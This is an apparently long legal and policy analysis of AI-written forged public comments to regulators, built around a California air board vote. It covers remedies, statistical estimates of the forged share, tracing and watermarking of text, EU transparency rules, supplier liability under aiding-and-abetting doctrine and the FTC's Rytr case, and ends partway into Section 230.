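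The agency could instead sue for fraud, arguing that it relied on the letters in its decision. But it would have to prove a financial loss, and a board that votes down a rule because of false information usually loses no money of its own. Its main injury is that it made a worse decision, or made the same decision for worse reasons.

### The public

Southern California's air district estimated that its heater rules would save 2,500 lives across the region over decades, so nobody can say which residents will become ill because the board rejected the rules. Other residents may have gained from the vote, because they can buy gas heaters without paying more to cover the proposed fees.

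Residents who breathe polluted air can have standing in federal court. But if they sued the platform or its client, they would have to show that forged letters caused the pollution by influencing a dozen board members, who each made their own decision. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court said that claimants cannot rely on speculation about how independent people will respond to a defendant's conduct.

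California's courts sometimes let residents sue an agency to enforce a public duty without showing a personal injury. That helps if an agency has skipped a required step, but the board had discretion to reject these rules. A company that loses a permit because of forged letters is in a stronger position because it can point to its own financial loss and a decision about its own project.

### Why penalties fit better than damages

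A civil penalty avoids most of these difficulties. A government lawyer has to prove that the defendant broke the law and how many times, but not that anyone lost money or that the letters changed the result, so a forged letter that nobody opened can count as a violation.

Disgorgement also works well against suppliers. The client in the example paid $120,000 for the 8,000 forged letters, and invoices would show how much of that went to the consultant, platform and model developer. In *People v. Ernst & Young* (2014), a New York appeals court allowed the Attorney General to seek disgorgement for fraud even without losses to individuals. Private claimants have fewer options. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that a private claimant under the unfair competition law could recover only money or property in which it had an ownership interest, so a resident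 who had never paid the platform could not take its profits.

Making the client disgorge its gain is harder, because a court would first have to decide what the board would have done without the letters. A penalty per letter avoids that question, but the people whose names were used may get nothing. A settlement could at least require the company to notify them and to ask the agency to correct its public file.

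### Did the emails decide the 7–5 vote?

The South Coast board rejected the heater rules 7–5, with one of its 13 members not voting. If one opponent had changed sides, the vote would have tied 6–6, which would ordinarily still have defeated the proposal. If two had, the rules would have passed 7–5, with a majority of the full board.

To find that forged emails decided the vote, a court would have to conclude that at least two of those seven members would have voted yes without them. It would have to separate the effect of the forged emails from that of the genuine ones among the 20,000, which were a legitimate influence. Most items on the agency's agenda attract fewer than ten comments, according to the Los Angeles Times report that Takemura cites. Even if 95% of the emails had been forged, the remaining 1,000 would have looked like unusually strong opposition.

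Board members also faced other pressures. Southern California Gas and allied groups had urged mayors and other officials to testify, send letters and pass resolutions against the rules, Takemura reports. The threat of a federal lawsuit gave members another reason to vote no. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* describes hours of live testimony from apparently real people on both sides. When the members explained their votes, many cited concerned citizens. One, Carlos Rodriguez, said some constituents were "ready to run him out of town". His remark is evidence that public opposition mattered to him, but that opposition could have come through emails, phone calls, meetings or all three.

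A simple calculation shows how much influence the forgeries would have needed. Suppose that each of the seven opponents had the same chance, *p*, of voting yes if the forged emails had not arrived, and that they decided independently. The chance that at least two would have switched is:

1 − (1 − *p*)⁷ − 7*p*(1 − *p*)⁶

Let *p* be the chance that a member who voted no would have voted yes without the forged emails. If *p* is 10%, the chance of a different result is about 15%. That chance rises to about 42% if *p* is 20%, and passes 50% if *p* is about 23%. So the forgeries could have decided the vote even if each member would probably have voted no anyway. But nobody knows *p*, and the calculation treats the votes as independent, although board members influence one another. A court would want evidence about particular members, such as a planned yes vote that changed after the emails arrived.

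That evidence is hard to get. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said courts should not probe the mental processes of administrative decision-makers. California's Supreme Court applied a similar rule to local legislators in *County of Los Angeles v. Superior Court* (1975). Lawyers can still use public statements, meeting recordings and some correspondence, but they may not be able to question members under oath about why they voted as they did.

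On the published evidence, the emails plausibly influenced the board, but a court could not responsibly find that the forged ones changed the result, because it doesn't yet know how many were forged.

### What can happen to a decision already taken

The simplest remedy is for the agency to decide again. Takemura reports that the South Coast board sent the heater proposals back to a committee but has announced no date for revisiting them. The board can vote again without proving fraud. It could reopen comments, confirm who sent them and explain how it treated the disputed emails.

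Anyone may petition a federal agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule. The agency can change its policy if it gives adequate reasons. If it denies the petition, a court can review the denial but usually defers to the agency.

A court may overturn a rule that relies on false evidence, such as forged accounts of what compliance costs households. It is much less likely to do so if the agency can defend the rule without the forgeries. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), for example, a federal appeals court largely upheld the net neutrality repeal. It sent back three issues to the agency (public safety, access to utility poles and a phone subsidy for poorer households), none of which concerned the fake comments.

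Proof of fabrication can also come too late. People often have only weeks or months to challenge an agency's decision in court, but New York's investigators took until 2021 to report on comments from 2017. A permit is also harder to reverse once its holder has started to build.

### What five replies can show

The air district contacted 172 supposed senders. Five answered, and three of them said they knew nothing about the letters. These replies are not enough to establish what share of the 20,000 emails were forged.

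If the five were a random sample of all the senders, a standard exact calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for the share of emails that were unauthorised, or about 3,000 to 19,000 emails.

The five were probably not a random sample, because people chose whether to reply. Someone angry about a forged letter may be more likely to answer than someone who sent their own. If only 20% of the emails were forged but victims were six times as likely to reply as real senders, victims would make up 60% of the replies, as in the district's results. The replies could also understate the share of forgeries, because emails from invented people with dead addresses would get no reply.

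The safest approach is to assume nothing about the 167 people who did not answer. If all of them had authorised their letters, only 3 of the 172 letters (1.7%) would be forged. If none of them had, 170 (98.8%) would be. This range covers only the people contacted. Planning Magazine reports that the district first found the emails suspicious from their language patterns and metadata, the technical details attached to each message. If staff then picked the most suspicious emails to check, the 172 would not represent the whole batch.

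The replies suggest that at least three people did not authorise their letters, unless they had forgotten. That justifies an investigation, but not a penalty calculated on thousands of violations. In *Duran v. U.S. Bank* (2014), California's Supreme Court rejected an award for unpaid overtime that relied on a sample of about 20 workers and had a margin of error of 43%. The court left open the use of sampling but required sound methods.

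### A sample that would settle the matter

The district would get a better answer by contacting fewer people and working much harder to reach them than by emailing more people. If it emailed all 20,000 senders and got replies at the same rate, it would have about 580 answers. The usual margin of error would fall to about 4 percentage points, but 97% of the senders would still not have replied.

| Approach | Contacted | Answered | Denied sending | Possible forged share among those contacted |
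|---|---|---|---|---|
| The district's check | 172 | 5 | 3 | 1.7% to 98.8% |
| Email everyone (hypothetical) | 20,000 | 580 | 348 | 1.7% to 98.8% |
| Random sample with persistent follow-up (hypothetical) | 400 | 320 | 192 | 48% to 68% |

The figures in the last column hold if everyone who answered was right, whatever the truth about those who didn't answer. Allowing for sampling error as well widens the final range to about 43% to 73%. Investigators could then say with some confidence that at least 8,600 of the 20,000 emails were unauthorised. The result might be much lower than in this example, which would also settle the matter.

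Such a survey could work as follows:

1. Save the complete file with its metadata, and combine duplicates so that each named sender appears once.
2. Draw 400 names at random, without regard to how suspicious the letters look.
3. Find each person through an independent source, such as the voter roll, because whoever forged a letter could have supplied a false email address or phone number. Try post, phone and a visit before giving up.
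4. Show each person the letter and ask neutrally whether they wrote it, approved it or agreed that someone could send it for them. Record "I don't remember" as a separate answer.
5. Put the same questions to people known to have sent genuine letters, to measure how often people forget.

The last step can change the estimate noticeably. If 10% of genuine senders wrongly deny their letters and every victim answers correctly, a denial rate of 60% means that about 56% of the letters were forged, because (60 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10) ≈ 0.56. Memories fade, so the survey should take place within weeks. More than a year after the South Coast vote, investigators would have to expect more mistakes and rely more on the companies' records.

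### Tracing a letter to a platform and a model

An email's header lists the servers it passed through. A forger can fake some of these lines, but not the ones the agency's own server adds on arrival. Many senders also attach a digital signature that ties the message to their internet domain. These details can usually show which company's system sent a letter. If the letter came through an agency's web form, the agency's server logs may instead record when it was submitted and from what internet address. None of this establishes whether the person named in the letter had agreed to it.

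Investigators need the platform's consent records to check whether people agreed to the comments. A good record includes what the person saw, what they clicked and when, and the final text they approved. The lead generators of 2017 invented such records, so investigators should compare them with independent evidence, such as an advertising network's visitor count. If 5,000 people supposedly signed on a page that had 600 visitors, most of the signatures are false. Thousands of consents from one internet address would also need explaining.

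Investigators can link the platform to the model with the logs of the developer's API, the connection the platform's software uses to request text. These logs can show which account requested a letter, which model wrote it and what instructions the model received. An instruction to write as 500 different local residents would be useful evidence, although a platform could also use it to draft samples for real supporters. Developers often delete the text of business customers' requests within weeks, so investigators need to ask them early to preserve it. Billing records last longer but show only how much text the customer bought. If the platform runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the developer has no logs.

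### How a text watermark works

A watermark can connect a letter to a model without access to the platform's records. In a design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key splits the model's possible next tokens (words or parts of words) into two groups at each step, and the model slightly favours one group. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count how many tokens come from the favoured group.

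If the groups are equal in size, ordinary text of 300 tokens should contain about 150 favoured ones. A letter of that length would contain 190 or more by chance only about twice in a million. In a 50-token note, a similar proportion is 32, and ordinary text reaches that about 3% of the time. Checking 20,000 human-written notes of that length at that threshold would wrongly flag about 600.

Rewriting a letter with another model can remove the watermark. A forger can also use a downloaded model that never adds one.

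### What the transparency laws require for text

California's AI Transparency Act does not require watermarks or other disclosures in AI-written letters. SB 1000, which amended the Act in September 2026, defines generative AI systems to include those that produce text. But the duties to embed a hidden disclosure and to offer a free verification tool cover only images, video and audio, according to the bill text from CalMatters (2026). SB 1000 also removed the Act's threshold of one million monthly users, so a small advocacy platform that produces its own publicly accessible AI system could come under the Act and face a penalty of $5,000 a day over unmarked campaign videos.

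European Union law does cover text. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to make their output machine-readable and detectable as AI-generated. Systems already on the market had until December 2, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under the European Commission's guidelines (2026), a provider may rely on a mark added by the developer of the underlying model but remains responsible for complying. An advocacy platform in Europe could therefore use its supplier's watermark if it checked that the watermark met the legal standard.

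A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. It requires signed metadata for images and documents. Plain text cannot carry such metadata, so it needs a watermark unless it is shorter than 200 tokens, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). The 300-token letters in the invented example would need a watermark, but many short emails to a councillor would not. PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, notes that the code presents logging and fingerprinting as additional methods, which let a provider keep a record of its output and later compare it with a suspicious letter. The European Commission (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the section for providers.

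Garina (2026) writes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that companies that break Article 50 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The law covers companies outside Europe if people in the EU use their system's output, but it would not ordinarily apply to letters sent only to a California board. A developer might still choose to watermark its text everywhere.

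Article 50 also requires businesses to visibly label some AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The Commission does not count private correspondence as published, so an email to a board member would probably need no label. A comment on a public website might need one, although it is usually meant to persuade the agency more than to inform the public. Text is exempt if a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must check the facts, so a supporter's quick click on "send" would not be enough.

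The Commission's guidelines explain that the machine-readable mark concerns how the content was made, not who made it. A watermark could help to identify the model behind a letter, but even perfect compliance would not reveal who the platform's customer was or whether the person named had agreed.

### Detecting AI text without a watermark

Other detectors look for patterns typical of AI writing. Some have improved greatly since the first chatbots. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that the best commercial tool it tested made almost no mistakes on medium and long passages. Results can be worse for short letters, text rewritten to avoid detection and models the detector's makers have not yet studied. According to Garina, the EU code does not yet treat this kind of detection as reliable enough.

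Small error rates matter when an agency checks thousands of letters. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human writing would flag 200 letters in a batch of 20,000 genuine ones. Discarding those letters automatically would exclude real residents' comments, so the agency should inquire about a flagged letter before deciding whether to reject it.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not identify which letters were forged. If AI wrote all 20,000 letters in the invented example, the detector would flag every one, including the 12,000 that real people had approved. If the platform had used an ordinary template instead, the detector would flag none, even though 8,000 would still be forged.

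## When does supplying the tool count as helping the fraud?

Suppliers to a campaign of fabricated comments have often sold it an ordinary service. The model developer sold text, and the platform may have sold only software. American courts can still hold a supplier liable for helping a customer commit fraud, but since 2023 the Supreme Court has made this harder to prove in federal cases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has older rules that require less. In 2024 it applied one of them to a company that sold AI writing software, but withdrew the case a year later.

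### The civil test for aiding and abetting

The leading case is *Halberstam v. Welch*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1983. Bernard Welch, a professional burglar, shot and killed Michael Halberstam, a doctor who came home during a break-in. Halberstam's widow sued Linda Hamilton, who had lived with Welch for five years. Hamilton took no part in the burglaries, but she kept the accounts and typed the letters for Welch's sales of stolen gold, silver and antiques. The court held her liable for the killing because violence was a foreseeable result of the burglaries she was helping Welch profit from.

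Under *Halberstam*, a claimant must prove three things:

1. The person whom the defendant helped committed a wrongful act that caused an injury.
2. The defendant was generally aware, when helping, of playing a part in something unlawful.
3. The defendant knowingly gave substantial assistance to the wrongful act.

The court used six factors to decide whether help is substantial: the nature of the wrongful act, the amount and kind of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship to the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind, and how long the help lasted. Hamilton was not there when Welch shot Halberstam, and her clerical work would have been harmless in an honest business. But she had done it for years, and the court concluded that she knew Welch was making money from crime.

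For AI-written letters, some of these factors favor liability and others weigh against it. A model may write every letter in a campaign, which is a lot of help. But the platform is usually one of the developer's many customers, and the developer may know nothing about the people named as senders.

Similarly, under federal criminal law, anyone who intentionally helps another person commit a federal crime can be punished as if they had committed it themselves. A supplier that deliberately helped a platform send forged letters to a federal agency could therefore be guilty of making false statements.

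### Twitter v. Taamneh

On January 1, 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under the Antiterrorism Act, which lets victims sue anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. The relatives said ISIS had used the companies' services for years to recruit members and raise money. They also said the companies knew this, removed too little of ISIS's material and promoted some of it through their recommendation algorithms.

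The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in 2023. It drew on *Halberstam* but warned lower courts against following that case's wording too rigidly. According to Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Liability Under Antiterrorism Act* (2023), the Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and the defendant must have aided the attack that injured the claimants. The companies had given ISIS the same service as everyone else, and nobody alleged that they had encouraged the group. Their algorithms matched posts to users whether or not the posts came from terrorists. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* notes that the Court resolved a companion case against Google on the same ground. It therefore did not have to interpret Section 230, the federal law that shields online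 services from liability for what others post.

The Court also said that a claimant needs stronger evidence of intent when the link between the help and the wrong is weaker. An AI developer's help is much closer to the wrong than Twitter's was, because the text a model writes is part of the forged letter itself, while a recruitment video on a social network is only distantly connected to a nightclub shooting. A court might therefore accept less evidence of the developer's intent, though it would still need some.

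### Smith & Wesson v. Mexico

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers over guns that reached Mexican drug cartels. Federal law generally shields gun manufacturers from lawsuits over other people's crimes, but it makes an exception for a company that knowingly breaks a law on gun sales. To use that exception, Mexico argued that the manufacturers had aided and abetted dealers who sold guns illegally to traffickers.

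The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in June 2025. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), set out three principles. Aiding and abetting normally concerns specific wrongful acts, so a claimant who alleges help with a whole category of crime must show that the help was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Failing to act is rarely enough unless the defendant had a separate duty to act. An ordinary merchant does not become liable for customers' crimes merely by knowing that some of them will misuse the goods.

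Kagan contrasted *Taamneh* with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which the Court upheld a mail-order pharmacy's conviction for helping a small-town doctor supply narcotics illegally. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Direct Sales sold this doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It offered discounts on the largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even though the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that doctors were using it as a source of illegal supply.

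Mexico had no comparable evidence. It did not identify particular illegal sales or name the dealers who made them. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, which sold to the dealers, and Mexico gave no reason to think that the manufacturers tracked individual dealers. The Court accepted that the manufacturers knew some dealers broke the law and could have done more to identify those dealers, but held that this was not enough to make the manufacturers accomplices.

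The 1943 decision is of limited help to someone suing an AI developer, because morphine was a tightly restricted drug and the Court distinguished it from ordinary goods. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Court had refused to treat sellers of sugar and yeast as conspirators merely because they knew their customers were distilling alcohol illegally. Text is more like sugar, because almost everyone who buys it has a lawful use for it.

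### Cox v. Sony

Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, and under its policy a subscriber could lose service after 13 notices. In that time it terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox maintained that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified in the notices. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, or just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

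All nine justices agreed to reverse the judgment against Cox in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), decided on March 25. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them. He held that a company is liable for contributing to its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended them to use its service for that purpose. A copyright owner can prove this intent in just two ways:

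- The company induced the infringement by actively encouraging it. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), for example, two companies had marketed file-sharing software as a tool for infringing copyright.
- The company sold a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Sony's own Betamax video recorder had passed this test in 1984, because people could lawfully record a television programme to watch later.

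Cox was not liable for knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it, because it had not encouraged infringement and people use the internet for many other things. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that the majority seemingly rejected an established test under which knowledge and a material contribution were enough for liability.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the Court should have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as a third route to liability. Under that doctrine, courts can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. If someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person, a court could find that they intentionally aided the shooting, even if they did not want it to happen.

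Cox did not know enough to support that inference. Each notice identified a connection but not the person using it, who might have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some of Cox's customers were regional internet companies with thousands of users. Sotomayor compared these companies to the distributors in *Smith & Wesson* because they were intermediaries between the supplier and the wrongdoers, and Cox did not control them.

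Sotomayor also argued that the majority had removed internet companies' incentive to act against infringement. In 1998 Congress protected them from some copyright claims if they had a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. A company that faces no liability for ignoring infringement does not need that protection. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, a provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who admits that a competitor cut them off after years of piracy.

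*Cox* governs copyright only. The majority was interpreting a statute that does not mention secondary liability, and it declined to go beyond the Court's earlier copyright decisions. A court hearing a claim for fraud or misuse of a name would apply the law on those wrongs, which is usually state law. Suppliers will probably still cite *Cox* by analogy, especially under a statute such as California's section 8319 that does not mention helpers.

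### Applying the tests to three suppliers

A developer that sells a general model and has received no complaint about an account is safe from liability under all these decisions. It gives the platform the same service it gives other customers, and can seldom tell from the requests whether the named senders agreed to the comments. The developer may suspect that some advocacy firms forge comments, but the gun manufacturers knew as much about some dealers and were not held liable.

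The answer is less certain if the developer ignores a warning. Suppose that in the invented example, after the model has written 10,000 of the 20,000 letters, the public body tells the developer which account produced them. It encloses signed statements from 40 people who never agreed to send a letter. The developer does not reply, and the account produces the other 10,000. If 40% of those are also forgeries, the developer has helped with 4,000 forged letters since the warning and earned $30 from the second 10,000 letters.

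If the rule in *Cox* applied, the developer would win, because it neither encouraged forgery nor sold a service tailored to forgery. Ordinary aiding and abetting is a closer question. The warning concerned one customer and one campaign, so it was much more specific than anything Mexico alleged. But the developer treated the account like any other and stood to gain only $30 in ordinary sales from the forgeries. A claimant could argue that the developer did more than fail to act, because its model kept writing the letters, but Cox also kept supplying the internet connections.

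A court would also consider whether the 40 statements showed that the platform itself was committing the fraud. They show that the letters were false, but a lead generator might have sold the platform invented consent records. In that case, the developer would have known which account the letters came from but not who was committing the fraud, and Cox was in a similar position with its regional internet companies. If the warning included evidence that the platform had made up the names itself, Sotomayor's reasoning would support inferring intent from the developer's decision to keep serving the platform.

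California courts have stated a test that may suit such a claim better. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), an appeals court said ordinary banking services can count as substantial assistance if the bank actually knows they are helping a customer commit a specific wrong. The claim in that case was inadequate because it described suspicious transactions without properly alleging that the banks knew of the specific wrong behind them. A detailed warning could give a defendant that knowledge.

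A platform that finds the senders and sends the letters is primarily liable, if it is liable at all. Whether the platform helped someone else's fraud becomes the issue when another company supplies the names and orders the mailing, as CiviClick's chief executive said had happened in North Carolina. Suppose a platform in this position guaranteed 20,000 letters and sent all of them from one email address.

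Neither fact proves that the platform intended to help with a fraud, since an honest platform could do both. But a single address can hide a fraud from its victims. Officials in North Carolina discovered the problem partly by replying to the supposed senders. If replies go to the platform instead, the people named may never hear about the letters, and the platform may be the only company that sees the officials' questions. What it did with those replies would be important evidence.

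A claimant would have a much stronger case with evidence like that in *Direct Sales*. Examples would be a platform offering a volume discount to a customer whose earlier lists had drawn complaints, or its sales staff suggesting that the customer turn off the step in which supporters confirm their letters. The software's design also matters. Most advocacy software has plenty of lawful uses, but a feature that invented local residents or filled in missing consent records would have hardly any.

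### Rules that require less than intent

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC has long applied it to companies that supply others with the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) traces this doctrine to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), in which a manufacturer had sold shops clothing falsely labeled as wool. The shops knew the labels were false, so the manufacturer argued that it had deceived nobody. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had still done wrong by giving the shops the means to defraud their customers.

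The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, which ended its case against the AI writing company Rytr, identifies at least three situations in which the doctrine may apply:

- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, and they use it to mislead consumers.
- A supplier sells a product that is inherently deceptive.
- A supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product to violate Section 5.

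The third situation matters most for AI because it can cover a product with many honest uses. "Reason to know" is also a lower standard than intent, and it can apply to a supplier that had the relevant facts but failed to draw the obvious conclusion. In *Waltham Watch v. FTC* (1963), a clockmaker licensed its famous trademark to another company, which used it to mislead buyers about who had made its clocks. As Ferguson explains, the clockmaker was liable because it knew about the deception and did nothing to stop it. A developer that ignores a detailed warning is in a similar position.

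The FTC has also considered writing this standard into a rule. In 2022 it proposed to ban the impersonation of governments and businesses, and to make companies liable for supplying the means to do it. Many commenters objected that this would impose strict liability on suppliers who did not know what their customers were doing. The FTC dropped the provision from the final rule in 2024, then proposed a new version limited to suppliers that "knew or had reason to know" that someone would use their goods or services for impersonation. The new proposal would also extend the rule to the impersonation of individuals, which most fabricated comments involve, but it creates no duty unless the FTC adopts it as a final rule.

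The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule already sets a standard of this kind. It forbids giving "substantial assistance or support" to a seller or telemarketer if the helper "knows or consciously avoids knowing" that they are breaking certain parts of the rule. The claimant does not have to show that the helper wanted the fraud to succeed. "Consciously avoids knowing" resembles wilful blindness, so mere carelessness would not make a company liable. In 2020 Globex Telecom, which supplied internet phone service, and associated defendants agreed to pay about $2.1 million to settle claims, including that they had helped a telemarketer sell bogus credit card debt relief. Globex's service was also an ordinary one that other customers used lawfully.

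None of these rules, as written, fits fabricated comments well. The telemarketing rule covers telephone campaigns that sell something or ask for charitable donations. Section 5 concerns commerce, and in deception cases the FTC must normally show that the conduct was likely to mislead consumers. A fabricated letter to an air quality board sells nothing, and it misleads officials rather than consumers. The FTC could more easily act against a lead generator that tricked people into giving their details. It might also bring a case over a campaign that distorted competition, as it did when it accused Unocal of misleading California's air regulator.

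Legislators could still borrow the standards for a law on public comments. The table shows the likely results if each one applied.

| Standard | Developer with no warning | Developer that ignores a detailed warning | Platform that guarantees volume or uses one address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement or a tailored service (*Cox*) | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable on those facts alone |
| Intentional help (*Taamneh*, *Smith & Wesson*) | Not liable | Uncertain | Not liable on those facts alone |
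| Knows or consciously avoids knowing (telemarketing) | Not liable | Probably liable | Liable if it suspected fraud and avoided checking |
| Knows or has reason to know (FTC) | Not liable | Probably liable | Liable if its records or complaints pointed to fraud |

### The Rytr case

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 functions, for tasks such as drafting emails, articles and story plots. Subscribers could generate unlimited text for $29 a month. One of the functions, added in April 2021, wrote product reviews and testimonials. The user entered a few keywords or a product's name and chose a tone, and the software produced up to three drafts at a time.

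On September 25, 2024, the FTC announced a complaint against Rytr, whose AI tool generated reviews, and a proposed settlement. The FTC said the reviews contained specific details unrelated to what the user had typed, so they would almost certainly be false if the user published them. According to the complaint, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. In a later reply to a public comment on the settlement, the FTC said the tool was designed to let users produce thousands of realistic reviews with almost no input.

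The FTC accused Rytr of supplying the means and instrumentalities of deception, and of engaging in an unfair practice by offering a service that generated unlimited false reviews. The proposed order, as the Federal Register (2024) describes it, would ban Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials, or advertised for that purpose. It would also require compliance reports and record-keeping, but no payment. Most of the order would last 20 years.

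The commissioners voted 3–2, with the two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissenting. According to Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*, this was the only case in the FTC's AI enforcement sweep that the commissioners did not approve unanimously.

Ferguson pointed out that the FTC had not identified a single published review written with Rytr. The tool could help an honest customer write a review, and Ferguson argued that the majority's theory would apply equally to pencils, printers and word processors. He accepted that a supplier of such a tool can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to deceive. He would have been more willing to support the complaint if the tool had no legitimate use. He also warned that punishing a company for a product that helps people write raised free speech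 problems.

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024) focused on the accusation of unfairness. She said the FTC had treated drafts as if users had posted them unread. A draft can be useful even where it is wrong. Someone reviewing dog shampoo might read a sentence about shedding, remember that their own dog had started shedding more, and correct the review to say so. She also thought a total ban went too far, because the harm came from what some users might do with the service.

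The FTC made the order final on December 16, 2024, again over both dissents. In July 2025, when Ferguson was the FTC's chairman, the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to direct the agency to review its past orders and set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC withdrew the Rytr order on December 22, 2025, with the company's consent. This was the agency's first step under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The FTC reports that the vote was 2–0.

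The FTC reasoned that the facts in the original complaint did not show a violation of Section 5, and that an order without a violation protected nobody and burdened innovation. The complaint came closest to showing knowledge with the heavy users, but it did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known that these people were using the reviews to deceive anyone, or even that they had published them.

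This is a serious weakness in the original case. Still, Holyoak's description of the tool as a drafting aid is hard to apply to the 24 heaviest users, since few people have bought enough products to write 10,000 genuine reviews. A narrower order could have required Rytr to ask such users what they were doing, while leaving the tool available to everyone else.

The withdrawal does not give AI suppliers a general exemption. The FTC explicitly kept the rule that a supplier can be liable if it has reason to know about a customer's deception. A case over fabricated comments could also avoid the gap in the evidence against Rytr, because public bodies keep the comments they receive.

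### Cutting off lawful users

If suppliers become liable after a warning, they may drop customers who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a law fined each supplier $100 for every forged letter it helped to produce after receiving a complaint, and the fine was certain if the complaint was true. A vague complaint arrives just as the invented campaign begins. The developer would earn $60 from the campaign but pay $800,000 if 8,000 of the letters were forged, so it would do better to refuse the work unless the chance that the complaint was true was below about 1 in 13,000. The platform would face the same fine but keep almost $120,000 from the campaign, so it would continue as long as that chance was below about 15%.

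The developer is therefore far more likely to cut off lawful campaigns, unless the customer brings it a lot of other business. Charities raised a similar concern in *Taamneh*. Tomaszewski, writing for the Charity & Security Network, says the network feared a broad rule could make nonprofits liable if their aid unintentionally reached people linked to terrorist groups.

The Supreme Court recognised this danger in a speech case, *Smith v. California* (1959), when it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The Court reasoned that booksellers would sell only books they had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books as well. The decision is a strong argument against strict liability for companies that supply text, but a weaker one against liability after a specific warning, because the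 supplier then has some knowledge.

A rule based only on intent has the opposite problem. It discourages suppliers from checking, just as making clients liable only for what they know discourages them. Suppliers have other reasons to investigate, such as their reputation and terms of use, but these may be weak when the customer pays on time. The music companies complained that Cox had been far more willing to cut off people who didn't pay than people who infringed copyright. After the ruling, the head of their trade association still maintained that Cox had "knowingly facilitated theft", according to PBS's *Supreme Court sides with Cox in copyright battle with record labels*.

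Much of the objection depends on what a supplier must do after a warning. If the only safe response is to close the account, lawful users will suffer. A law could instead require a reasonable inquiry, and only when the warning identifies particular letters and includes evidence that they are false. The developer could pass the warning to the platform and ask for the consent records behind those letters. The campaign could continue if the platform produced them. Otherwise, the developer could stop that campaign without closing the whole account. The inquiry would cost the developer more than the $60 it earns from the campaign, but an honest platform should be able to find the records quickly.

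The law would also have to deal with false complaints, because a campaign's opponents would gain from having it suspended just before a vote. The 1998 copyright law is a partial model, since it lets users contest some removals and makes people liable for damages if they knowingly misrepresent that material infringes copyright. Speed matters even more for public comments. If a supplier suspended the invented campaign and the comment period closed before the supplier finished checking, 12,000 people who had agreed to send a letter could miss their chance to comment.

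## Does the immunity of online intermediaries cover AI-written text?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from most lawsuits over what other people write. A platform or model developer accused of helping with forged comments would probably raise this defense first, because it can end a case before the plaintiff sees any of the company's internal records. It should not protect a company that itself puts people's names on letters without their consent. As of August 2026, no appeals court had decided whether Section 230 protects a company whose AI model writes the letters. Lower court rulings so far suggest that it does not if the AI wrote the part that makes the letters unlawful.

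### The three elements

Section 230(c)(1) forbids courts to treat a provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Most courts split this into three elements, as Crowell & Moring, a law firm, explains. The defendant must show that:

1. It provides or uses an "interactive computer service". The definition covers almost any service that gives several users access to a server. An advocacy platform meets it, and a developer that sells text through an API probably does too.
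2. The claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of the information. A lawsuit over the content of a forged letter normally does this. A lawsuit accusing the platform of lying to its own customer about consent does not.
3. Another "information content provider" supplied the information.

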